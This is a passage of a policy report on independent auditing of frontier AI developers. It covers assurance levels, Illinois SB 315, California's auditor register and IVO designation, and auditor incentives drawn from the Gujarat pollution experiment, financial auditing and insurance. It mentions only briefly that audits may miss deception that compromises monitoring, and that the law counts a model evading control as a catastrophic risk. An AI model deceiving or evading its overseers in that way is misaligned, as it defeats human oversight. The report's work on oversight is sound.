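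Limited and reasonable assurance are too broad as categories to distinguish the many kinds of audit between a three-week test and years inside a company. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to cover that range. At higher levels, the auditor accepts fewer claims without checking them.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
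|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Undisclosed systems, practices that differ from the documents, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to models' internals; samples of training records; decision records; staff across the company | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
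| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independently chosen teams; tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

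Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates. They also give a sample conclusion for each level. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that it found no evidence in three weeks that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. This is the negative wording used for limited assurance. At AAL-2, it might report that it reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. At AAL-3, it could add that the company's computing records show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size.

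The most important difference between the levels is whether an audit can catch fraud as well as error. Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes and carelessness, but are unlikely to catch a company that sets out to deceive. AAL-3 would expose most concealment. AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can. It borrows from arms control because the United States and China might one day need to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

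An assurance level describes how much confidence there is in the audit's conclusion, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor.

For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be achievable by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. They thought AAL-3 might be achievable by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027. The employee-level access that Anthropic gave METR in October 2026 goes well beyond the access in a typical AAL-1 audit, but an AAL-3 audit also needs several accredited auditors, years of work and automated monitoring.

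### Illinois SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly had passed the bill, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

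A "large frontier developer" must have an audit. This is a company that has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later.

The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which requires a developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk. The auditor therefore has to check whether the company follows its own rules. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights and risks from internal use. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident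 causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This definition excludes emotional dependence and most ordinary fraud.

The audit covers only part of the Act, although law firms' summaries tend to describe it as covering the whole Act. The duties to report safety incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor need not examine them. However, the framework must cover how the company responds to incidents.

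The Act does not require a separate finding on adequacy. The framework must describe how the developer defines its thresholds, but the Act sets no minimum standard for them. The developer with the one-hour hacking test could receive a clean report. It could also loosen the test further if it published the change and a justification within 30 days. An auditor may recommend improvements, but the Act ties these to the company's processes for ensuring compliance.

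An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the results. The Act does not create a body to approve or accredit auditors.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Standards such as ISAE 3000 can guide an auditor in planning the work and wording a conclusion, but they do not explain how to tell whether a company has properly tested a model for hacking skills. The Act also does not specify the level of assurance, so a few weeks of reading documents and a six-month investigation might both satisfy it.

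The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act does not mention staff interviews or direct access to a model, so the developer and auditor could disagree about whether these count as "materials".

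**The report.** The auditor must produce a report that contains:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and any recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority;
- the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and the procedures for managing them;
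- the methods and the kind of information reviewed; and
- the lead auditor's signature "certifying the results of the audit".

This is only the auditor's own opinion, despite the word "certifying". The Act does not define "substantially complied" or use the categories of unqualified, qualified and adverse. The required account of deviations partly makes up for this, since readers can judge how serious they are.

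**Publication.** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act allows redactions in that version too. Another clause exempts unredacted reports that the state holds from public records requests, so the legislature evidently expected officials to obtain some of them, although the Act does not clearly give them the right to do so.

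Only the Attorney General can sue under Illinois SB 315. A court can impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company violates the law if it fails to have an audit, makes materially false statements about compliance or fails to follow its own framework. An unfavourable report is not a violation in itself, but Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns companies that audit reports could guide regulators and be used as evidence in court.

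The first penalty is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue and is about the same as the estimated cost of one AAL-2 audit. The fine alone gives a large developer little reason to pay for a thorough audit. Bad publicity and customers who want to see the report may be stronger incentives.

The framework duty also begins on 1 January 2028, and the Act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit. An auditor who starts immediately will have very little conduct to examine, so the first useful reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029. A federal audit duty, such as the one in the proposed FRONTIER Act, could replace the Illinois duty if the state agency judged the federal requirements substantially equivalent or stricter.

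### Transparency without an audit: California and New York

Illinois based its law on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both of which date from late 2025, according to Capitol News Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws share a core template, to which Illinois added the audit, stronger internal whistleblower channels and a ban on local AI regulation.

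California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework, assess and disclose catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents. Each state's attorney general enforces these duties. According to Levi and colleagues, the deadline for reporting incidents is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Cooley notes that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an independent audit.

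These duties still have force, because a published framework commits the company to something specific that journalists, employees and investigators can compare with what it does. But outsiders see little of what happens inside the company, so they may learn of a quiet breach only through a whistleblower or an accident. An auditor in Illinois would look for breaches before that happened. The three laws call for similar frameworks, so a company would probably use one document for all three states, and the Illinois audit would then also benefit readers in California and New York.

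### The case for internal audit

A company can use internal auditors to check its own compliance. These are employees or contractors who review the company's controls and report to its board, not to the managers whose work they review. They are standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that AI developers should consider having them too.

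The case for internal auditors rests largely on access and continuity. They can examine highly sensitive material without sending it outside the company, learn how safety procedures work in practice, and check months later whether anyone fixed a problem. Speed also matters. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so a company could release three between annual audits. After an incident, an internal team could complete a focused review in six to eight weeks, though with only limited assurance.

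Internal auditors could examine the model, the systems around it or the company's governance. Examining the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it costs the most and its findings go out of date fastest. Governance reviews cost less and stay valid longer, but can miss what happens in practice. For example, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents before its 2017 data breach. An auditor who read only the policies could have been satisfied, but the company had left known software vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers used them.

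In an internal audit, the company is still assessing itself. Reporting to the board helps, but the board also has an interest in a successful release, and staff who move over from a safety team may audit controls they helped design. Brundage and colleagues think internal audit is not independent enough to give credible assurance on its own. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which an internal chief audit executive runs the programme and brings in outside specialists. This would add expertise and credibility, but the company would still choose the specialists and decide what they could see.

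Outside reviewers also depend on work done inside the company. According to Gomez and colleagues, when METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, it relied mainly on the company's answers about detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect most of the sensitive evidence behind them. A strong internal audit team could have tested those answers first.

Brundage and colleagues report that companies have credited external review with strengthening their own evaluations. The companies had agreed to these reviews, usually on terms they had negotiated. By contrast, Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* describes the compulsory audits in SB 315 as contentious among some industry groups. Under that law, a company cannot decline the audit or keep an unfavourable conclusion private.

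## Who chooses, pays and can sue the auditor

Illinois' SB 315 lets the developer choose and pay its auditor, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for the same rule for evaluators who work inside AI companies. California law also has independence tests. These rules stop a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor can still hope that the developer will hire it again next year.

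The prospect of renewal can be worth more to an auditor than the profit on a single audit. Suppose an auditor charges a flat $1 million a year and keeps $200,000 as profit. If it gives favourable opinions, its contract has a 90% chance of being renewed each year, so it can expect nine more years of work on average. An unfavourable opinion cuts the chance of the next renewal to 50%, after which it returns to 90%, so the auditor can expect only five more years. Giving an honest unfavourable opinion therefore costs it four years' expected profit, or $800,000, even though this year's fee is the same either way.

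Evaluators that charge nothing face a similar pressure because they need developers to give them access to models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an assessor may soften its findings to protect its access to future models, and METR has acknowledged that such concerns affected how it drafted its report on OpenAI. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the Forum's AEF-1 standard cannot remove this pressure. Bak-Coleman also finds that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could be negotiating for a job at the company whose model it is testing.

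Funding evaluators through donations avoids fees but creates other ties. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces many of the Forum's twelve members to a small circle of philanthropists and to staff who move between evaluators, foundations and AI companies. These ties could give evaluators a motive to be lenient, but they don't show that any evaluator changed a finding. To measure how much a conflict of interest distorts results, someone has to repeat the assessor's work, and the best-known study to do so was about factories.

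### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each plant in the group studied hired and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year to measure pollution. The state regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off those that cheated, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, some auditors were probably not taking all the readings. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees.

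Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system in an experiment with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. In 2009 they randomly assigned about half of the plants to a reformed audit system for two years and left the rest under the old rules.

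The researchers assigned each plant in the reformed group an auditor at random, and the plant could not refuse the assignment. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

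Late in the second year, the same colleges checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. About 56% of those readings were within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported about 85% as compliant, a false-report rate of 29 percentage points. Auditors reported particulate air pollution between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of plants, while the colleges found levels in that range at only 19%. A reading just below the limit presumably attracted less attention than a very low one.

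The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to roughly five. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at plants in the reformed group, so the reforms probably did not succeed merely by attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting continued, however, and suspiciously many particulate readings still fell just under the limit.

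Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other group about six months after the last audit visits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. This estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

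The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The dirtiest plants had cleaned up the most, but often not enough to comply. Accurate audits changed behaviour mainly at these plants because they had reason to fear the regulator. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of those against plants less than 1.5 times over.

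Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each part of the package contributed, because every plant in the reformed group received all of it. They had too few plants to test the parts separately. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay had a separate effect, but other changes at the turn of the year could have contributed. There is also tentative evidence that a recent repeat check made auditors more careful at plants under the old rules. There is no comparable evidence on the separate effects of random assignment or central payment, the two changes that proposals for AI most often copy.

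The parts may also depend on each other. Without repeat checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and keep inventing readings. If repeat checks were the only change, auditors known for leniency would still win clients. A legislature that adopted only central payment therefore could not assume an 80% reduction.

The experiment's lessons apply only partly to frontier AI. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same instrument, but two competent teams can disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, so checking one reading in five revealed which auditors were unreliable. With six developers and one audit each per year, checking one audit in five would mean about one check a year. An AI regulator would have to check nearly every audit, or repeat selected tests within each one. The extra cost may be justified, since Duflo and colleagues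 tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300 in Gujarat.

### Financial auditing after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after publishing misleading accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit corporation supervised by the federal securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The PCAOB decides which firms may audit public companies, investigates them and can fine them. Its inspectors visit the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years, and review a sample of audits to check whether the auditors' work supported their opinions.

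Congress moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of its board, but the company still pays. Congress declined to make companies change audit firms periodically, although three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of it. Other rules restricted the consulting that audit firms could sell to the companies they audit. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

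Credit ratings offer evidence that the hope of future business matters even without a contingent fee. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake. This pattern is what a conflict of interest would produce, but the study was not an experiment, so the companies that brought in more business may have differed in other ways.

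Inspection is the closest thing in financial auditing to Gujarat's repeat checks. An inspector who reads the auditor's file can see that someone skipped a step, but may miss a wrong conclusion if the paperwork is in order. Brundage and colleagues note that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, and they cite Enron and Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, as lessons in auditor independence. They want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI that could revoke accreditation and whose standards would need final approval from government. An inspector of AI audits could also rerun some of the auditor's tests on a stored copy of the model.

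Other proposals would change who selects the assessor, who pays it, or who loses money when it is wrong. The table compares them with the Illinois law and the Gujarat reform.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What a lenient assessor risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Its reputation, and perhaps a lawsuit |
| Gujarat reform | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Lower pay and loss of future work |
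| Regulatory markets | The developer, from licensed firms | The developer | Its licence |
| Clearinghouse | A neutral intermediary | Industry fees, through the clearinghouse | Its accreditation |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | The custom of an insurer that has to pay claims |

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets". In their proposal, summarised in the AI Frontiers essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the government would set the level of safety it wants and license private regulators to achieve it. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete for their business. Supporters expect these specialists, like private auditors, to keep up with the technology better than the state can.

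Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organizations, has turned a related idea into model legislation. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary system in which companies that opt in to verification gain a trusted signal and greater legal certainty. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an advocate of the approach compares verification to a crash test. The Illinois audit checks compliance, which may not be adequate for safety. Testing the product itself would close that gap, but only if the government can state the safety outcome precisely enough to test.

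The AI Frontiers essay objects that the developer still selects and pays its verifier. Gujarat's old system supports the objection. Certified firms there competed for clients, and many filed false reports even though they could lose their certificates. Defenders can reply that Gujarat's regulator barely read the reports, and that a government actively supervising its licensees would get better results.

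Supervision is easiest when bad outcomes are frequent. A government could compare two private regulators of self-driving cars by counting crashes. When disasters are rare, it has much less evidence. Suppose the law allows each regulator's clients a combined 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and a lax regulator lets its clients reach 5%. After five years, the strict regulator has a 95% chance of a clean record, but the lax one still has a 77% chance. The government would probably see no difference between them. It would have to judge the regulators by the quality of their testing, which would require much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to get from the private sector.

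According to the AI Frontiers essay, Connecticut's pilot would let voluntary certification help a company in court without shielding it entirely. The more a certificate helps in a lawsuit, the more a developer gains from finding a lenient verifier. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

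### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes to take the choice of auditor away from the developer. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign audits as a neutral intermediary. Government would directly oversee the audit firms. The Federation prefers this to an agency that does the audits itself because it believes recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

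This proposal is the closest to the Gujarat reform. It would assign auditors neutrally and pay them centrally, and government inspectors could provide the repeat checks by rerunning tests. It would also help new audit firms, which could get work without first persuading a developer to hire them.

If fees are voluntary, a developer that expects a harsh audit can stay out and one that dislikes its auditor can leave, so the clearinghouse would have a reason to keep companies happy. A compulsory levy would fix this. At 0.1% of revenue, a company at Illinois' threshold of $500 million would pay $500,000 a year, which is within the estimated cost of an audit at the lowest AI Assurance Level. Larger companies would pay more, which could subsidise deeper audits where the risk is greatest.

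Random assignment is also harder with a small pool of specialists. A biosecurity group cannot replace a team that tests computer security, and some groups may have conflicts of interest with a particular developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years at a time where a client's business takes a long time to learn, as in finance. Multi-year terms would also suit AI companies, but they give the auditor and the developer time to grow close. The clearinghouse could limit this by fixing the term in advance and barring the developer from extending it.

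Developers will worry about revealing their secrets to a firm they did not choose. The clearinghouse could let them object on stated grounds, such as poor security or work for a competitor, and rule on the objections itself. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes a similar pooled fund, with an independent manager and eligibility rules that require strong internal security. It adds that funding is not enough without professional rules and structural checks, such as having a second person review each piece of work.

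### Compulsory liability insurance

The AI Frontiers essay's own alternative is to require AI developers by law to carry liability insurance. Insurers would have to pay when a model harmed others, so they would want to know how dangerous it was before setting a price, and could hire assessors to find out. The essay cites as a precedent the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund to rate vehicles. It argues that the institute's ratings stay honest because insurers lose money on inaccurate ones.

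Insurance could also make developers invest more in safety. A post from the Institute for Law and AI compares this to fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, but its owner has little reason to pay for that benefit. An insurer that covers the whole street saves money whenever a fire doesn't spread, so it has more reason to encourage precautions. The post's author works for the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the idea.

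The most obvious objection is that nobody has a record of claims from AI catastrophes, whereas car insurers can count millions of accidents. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $10 billion, and experts put its yearly probability anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50. The expected loss would be $10 million to $200 million a year, before the insurer adds its costs and profit. An insurer might charge close to the upper figure or refuse to sell, and the developer could not tell from the price whether its safeguards were any good.

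Supporters reply that insurers already cover some nuclear and terrorism risks, for which claims are also rare, by modelling scenarios and capping payouts. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes raising more money through catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments from the developer, but could lose that money if a defined catastrophe occurred. Regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of a licence. The bond's price would combine the judgements of many investors, but they would be guessing from the same thin evidence as insurers.

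The government could also act as the insurer. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory programme for developers of models above a certain level of computing power. The government would promise to cover disaster losses and charge developers according to their risk. This would solve the shortage of private capital, but officials would still have to work out each developer's charge. Trout also acknowledges that governments, like companies, could not pay for an existential catastrophe.

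Insurers may not know enough about their clients. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that carriers cannot see which models their clients run or whether the claimed controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify clients' security, so insurers could price risk but did little to reduce it. *Investigating an insurance for AI startup* says that the leading AI companies are mostly large enough to do without outside insurance and know the risks far better than an insurer would. Requiring them to buy insurance would not make them candid about those risks. The insurer would still need audits with deep access, so compulsory insurance would change who hires the auditor but would not make the audit any easier.

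Policy limits also weaken insurers' incentive to prevent harm above the limit. An insurer that pays at most $1 billion has no financial reason to prevent a disaster from causing $50 billion of harm rather than $1 billion. The developer may have little reason either, once the damage exceeds everything it owns. Lawyers call such a defendant "judgment-proof". A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes that rival developers share the liability that a failed company cannot pay. They might then form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done, and monitor each other's safety practices. Rivals would be better informed than an ordinary insurer, but they might also use the arrangement to slow a competitor or agree on undemanding standards.

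Insurance is therefore most promising for losses large enough to concern an insurer but small enough for it to cover. For those losses, the insurer has more reason than a developer or a licensed verifier to want an accurate report. For the largest risks, a public body would still have to check the auditor's work. Brundage and colleagues see insurers as natural clients for auditors but find too little evidence to recommend any one payment model.

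### Who can sue the auditor?

An auditor's client can usually sue it for breach of contract or negligence, but a developer that received a flattering report has little reason to. Customers, investors and accident victims are more likely to have a grievance, but courts have been wary of their claims. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that accountants did not owe a duty of care to a lender who had relied on their work, though the lender could still sue for fraud. The court feared that one careless mistake could expose an accountant to unlimited claims from any number of people. Some courts have since allowed claims by people who the auditor knew would rely on the report. Someone injured in an AI-assisted cyberattack will probably never have heard of the audit, and so could not have relied on it.

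Broader liability would give auditors a reason to be careful, but it could also drive them away. For example, an auditor might charge $1 million for an audit that has a 0.2% chance of missing a flaw that leads to $1 billion of harm. If another $400,000 of testing would halve that chance, it would reduce the expected harm by $1 million and be worth doing.

An auditor that had to pay for all the harm, and could afford to, would do the testing. But it would still face an expected loss of $1 million from the remaining 0.1% chance of harm, as much as its entire fee, so it would have to double its price or turn down the job. Insurers might refuse to cover it for the same reasons they hesitate to cover developers. The auditor would be most likely to refuse the riskiest models, which most need an audit.

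A small auditor with only $20 million to lose would have hardly any reason to take extra care, even if its liability were unlimited on paper. Halving the chance of disaster would save it an expected $20,000, far less than the $400,000 cost of testing. The firms most willing to audit a dangerous model could therefore be those with the least to lose.

Complete immunity solves the shortage of auditors but removes even that small financial incentive. A compromise is to cap damages, or to protect auditors who follow professional standards while leaving them liable for fraud and gross negligence. Brundage and colleagues favour targeted "safe harbors", which would legally protect good-faith auditing that follows established best practice, without leaving a gap in liability. Courts would need detailed standards to tell careful audits from careless ones, and AI auditing still lacks them. The FRONTIER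 Act, which is before Congress, contains an immunity clause.

A cap also has to be very high to make the auditor in the example spend the extra $400,000 on testing. Since the testing reduces the chance of disaster by one in a thousand, the auditor would need to face damages of at least $400 million, which few AI auditors could pay. Repeat checks and inspections can expose careless work before the model harms anyone, and the auditor can then lose its licence or receive a smaller fee, whereas a lawsuit comes only after the harm.

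## How auditors are registered, licensed or accredited

Illinois' SB 315 requires auditors of frontier developers to be competent, but no official has to check their competence before they start work. In 2026, California passed two laws on who may assess AI systems and Virginia ordered a study of the same question, but neither state's measures require frontier developers to hire an assessor.

### Five forms of qualification

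The table lists the ways a public or professional body can recognise an assessor, from the weakest to the strongest as they usually work.

| Form | What the body examines | Who can refuse or withdraw it | What it leaves open about a single audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Whether the auditor has supplied the required details | The agency that keeps the register, usually for missing information or later misconduct | Whether the auditor is any good |
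| Designation | Whether an organisation meets published criteria for a role | The public authority that designates it | Whether the auditor used the methods it described when it applied |
| Professional certification | One person's knowledge and experience, usually through an exam and a work record | The professional body, for example after an ethics complaint | Whether that person did the work, with enough time and access |
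| Accreditation | An organisation's competence and impartiality for named tasks, partly by watching its staff at work | The accreditation body, which can also shorten the list of tasks | Whether this audit was as careful as the ones the accreditor watched |
| Licence | Whatever the statute requires, which may include accreditation or certified staff | A government authority, usually subject to appeal | Whether the finding is correct |

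The order is only rough, because a qualification can be demanding in two ways. The body that grants it may examine assessors closely, and the law may require it for anyone doing the work. California bans unregistered auditors, but officials examine applicants to its new register only lightly and don't test their skill. Because of the ban, registration has the legal effect of a licence, and Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* describes the scheme as a licensing process.

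No qualification guarantees honest work either, as the false reports by Gujarat's certified auditors showed.

### AB 1405: California's compulsory register

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September 2026. Under the first, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must be registered with the state's Government Operations Agency from 1 January 2029. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law.

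An accounting firm that checks whether a developer follows the safety framework required by California's SB 53 would almost certainly have to register. A research group that measures a model's hacking skills probably would not, because it tests the model rather than the company's legal controls. It is less clear whether a developer's own internal auditors would have to register. The law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system for a third party, which seems to exclude them, but the ban applies to any "person" who conducts a covered audit. The agency could settle this by regulation.

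To register, an auditor supplies:

- its name and contact details;
- the California laws under which it audits;
- any certifications or accreditations it holds;
- a description of its services in at most 500 words; and
- a standard operating procedure, which cites the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods.

The agency publishes this information, apart from trade secrets that the auditor has redacted from the procedure. It also issues a registration number, which the auditor must display in its advertising. The law lists no grounds for rejecting an applicant and doesn't require officials to check whether the procedure works. The register must carry a notice that registration is not an endorsement by the state.

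Even a light register costs money. According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), the agency expected an earlier version of the bill to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law caps registration fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If fees had to cover the full estimate and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford this, but a small nonprofit might not be able to, so the agency may need money from the general budget to avoid driving out specialists.

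**Independence.** The duties that come with registration are stricter than the entry requirements. A registered auditor may not take on an audit if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though reasonable pay for the audit does not count. It may not assess a system or control that it materially helped to design, build or run. Nobody working on the audit may seek or accept a job with the audited company. The auditor may not assign anyone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months in a role materially involved in the subject of the audit.

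These rules cover the most obvious conflicts of interest but allow an auditor's staff to start job talks with the company the day after they finish the audit. An earlier version of the bill, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), would have made them wait 12 months. The final law does not mention fees that depend on the audit's result, although its general rule on financial interests probably forbids them.

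**Confidentiality.** The earlier version barred auditors from disclosing a company's confidential information except with written permission or in listed circumstances, such as a court order or an official inquiry from a regulator. The legislature dropped this clause. Developers can replace the lost statutory protection with a contract. Regulators may have lost more, because a contract could be stricter, for example by omitting the express exception for official inquiries.

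Industry groups asked for a duty of confidentiality in a letter opposing AB 1405. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the companion bill, quotes the letter and a policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026. The framework would forbid evaluators to disclose trade secrets but generally let them publish their concerns. That approach would be better for readers than leaving confidentiality to each contract, since a developer has more bargaining power than most of its assessors.

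A registered auditor must give the audited company a signed report on the scope and results of the audit, with enough documentation to show how it reached the results. The report must state whether the company followed its internal safety standards within the audit's scope, and suggest remedies for deficiencies where appropriate. It must also disclose anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the auditor's access. This disclosure requirement would have improved many of the evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues scored poorly.

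The law doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state, so officials could keep a complete list of auditors without reading any audits. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years, so an investigator would have records to examine.

Any member of the public can report a registered auditor for misconduct through the agency's website. The agency decides whether to investigate. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General, after giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

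An audit firm may not punish employees who reasonably believe it has broken AB 1405 and report it to the agency, the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. This protection does not cover an employee who reports that the developer is hiding a dangerous model, although other whistleblower laws might.

Licensed accountants must also register, but the law treats them as meeting its independence and reporting rules if they follow their profession's standards and their report covers the required subjects. If the agency decides that an accountant in good standing has violated the law, it refers the matter to the California Board of Accountancy. The Board has long experience of disciplining auditors, but its expertise is in accounting, so it may struggle to judge whether a firm was competent to assess controls on a frontier model.

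### SB 813: a voluntary designation

The second law creates an optional status for AI auditors, called an independent verification organization (IVO). According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency designates auditors as IVOs for their demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing the metrics and methods for doing so.

An applicant must show its qualifications, describe the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use, and supply any documents the agency needs to check the application. The agency will write the detailed criteria, but must consider whether the applicant can assess risks, has staff with enough technical expertise and manages conflicts of interest. An IVO may charge the companies it assesses a market rate, but its pay must not depend on the result. Its operations, management and conclusions must be independent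 of those companies.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These have to take account of:

- failures to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations in an application, audit report or required disclosure;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- inadequate documentation;
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence; and
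- lapses in cybersecurity.

Cybersecurity is an unusual item in a list of this kind, but a sensible one for organisations that may hold a developer's secrets.

Under SB 813, the agency has until 1 January 2028 to prepare the application rules, criteria and procedures, but there is no date by which it must designate anyone.

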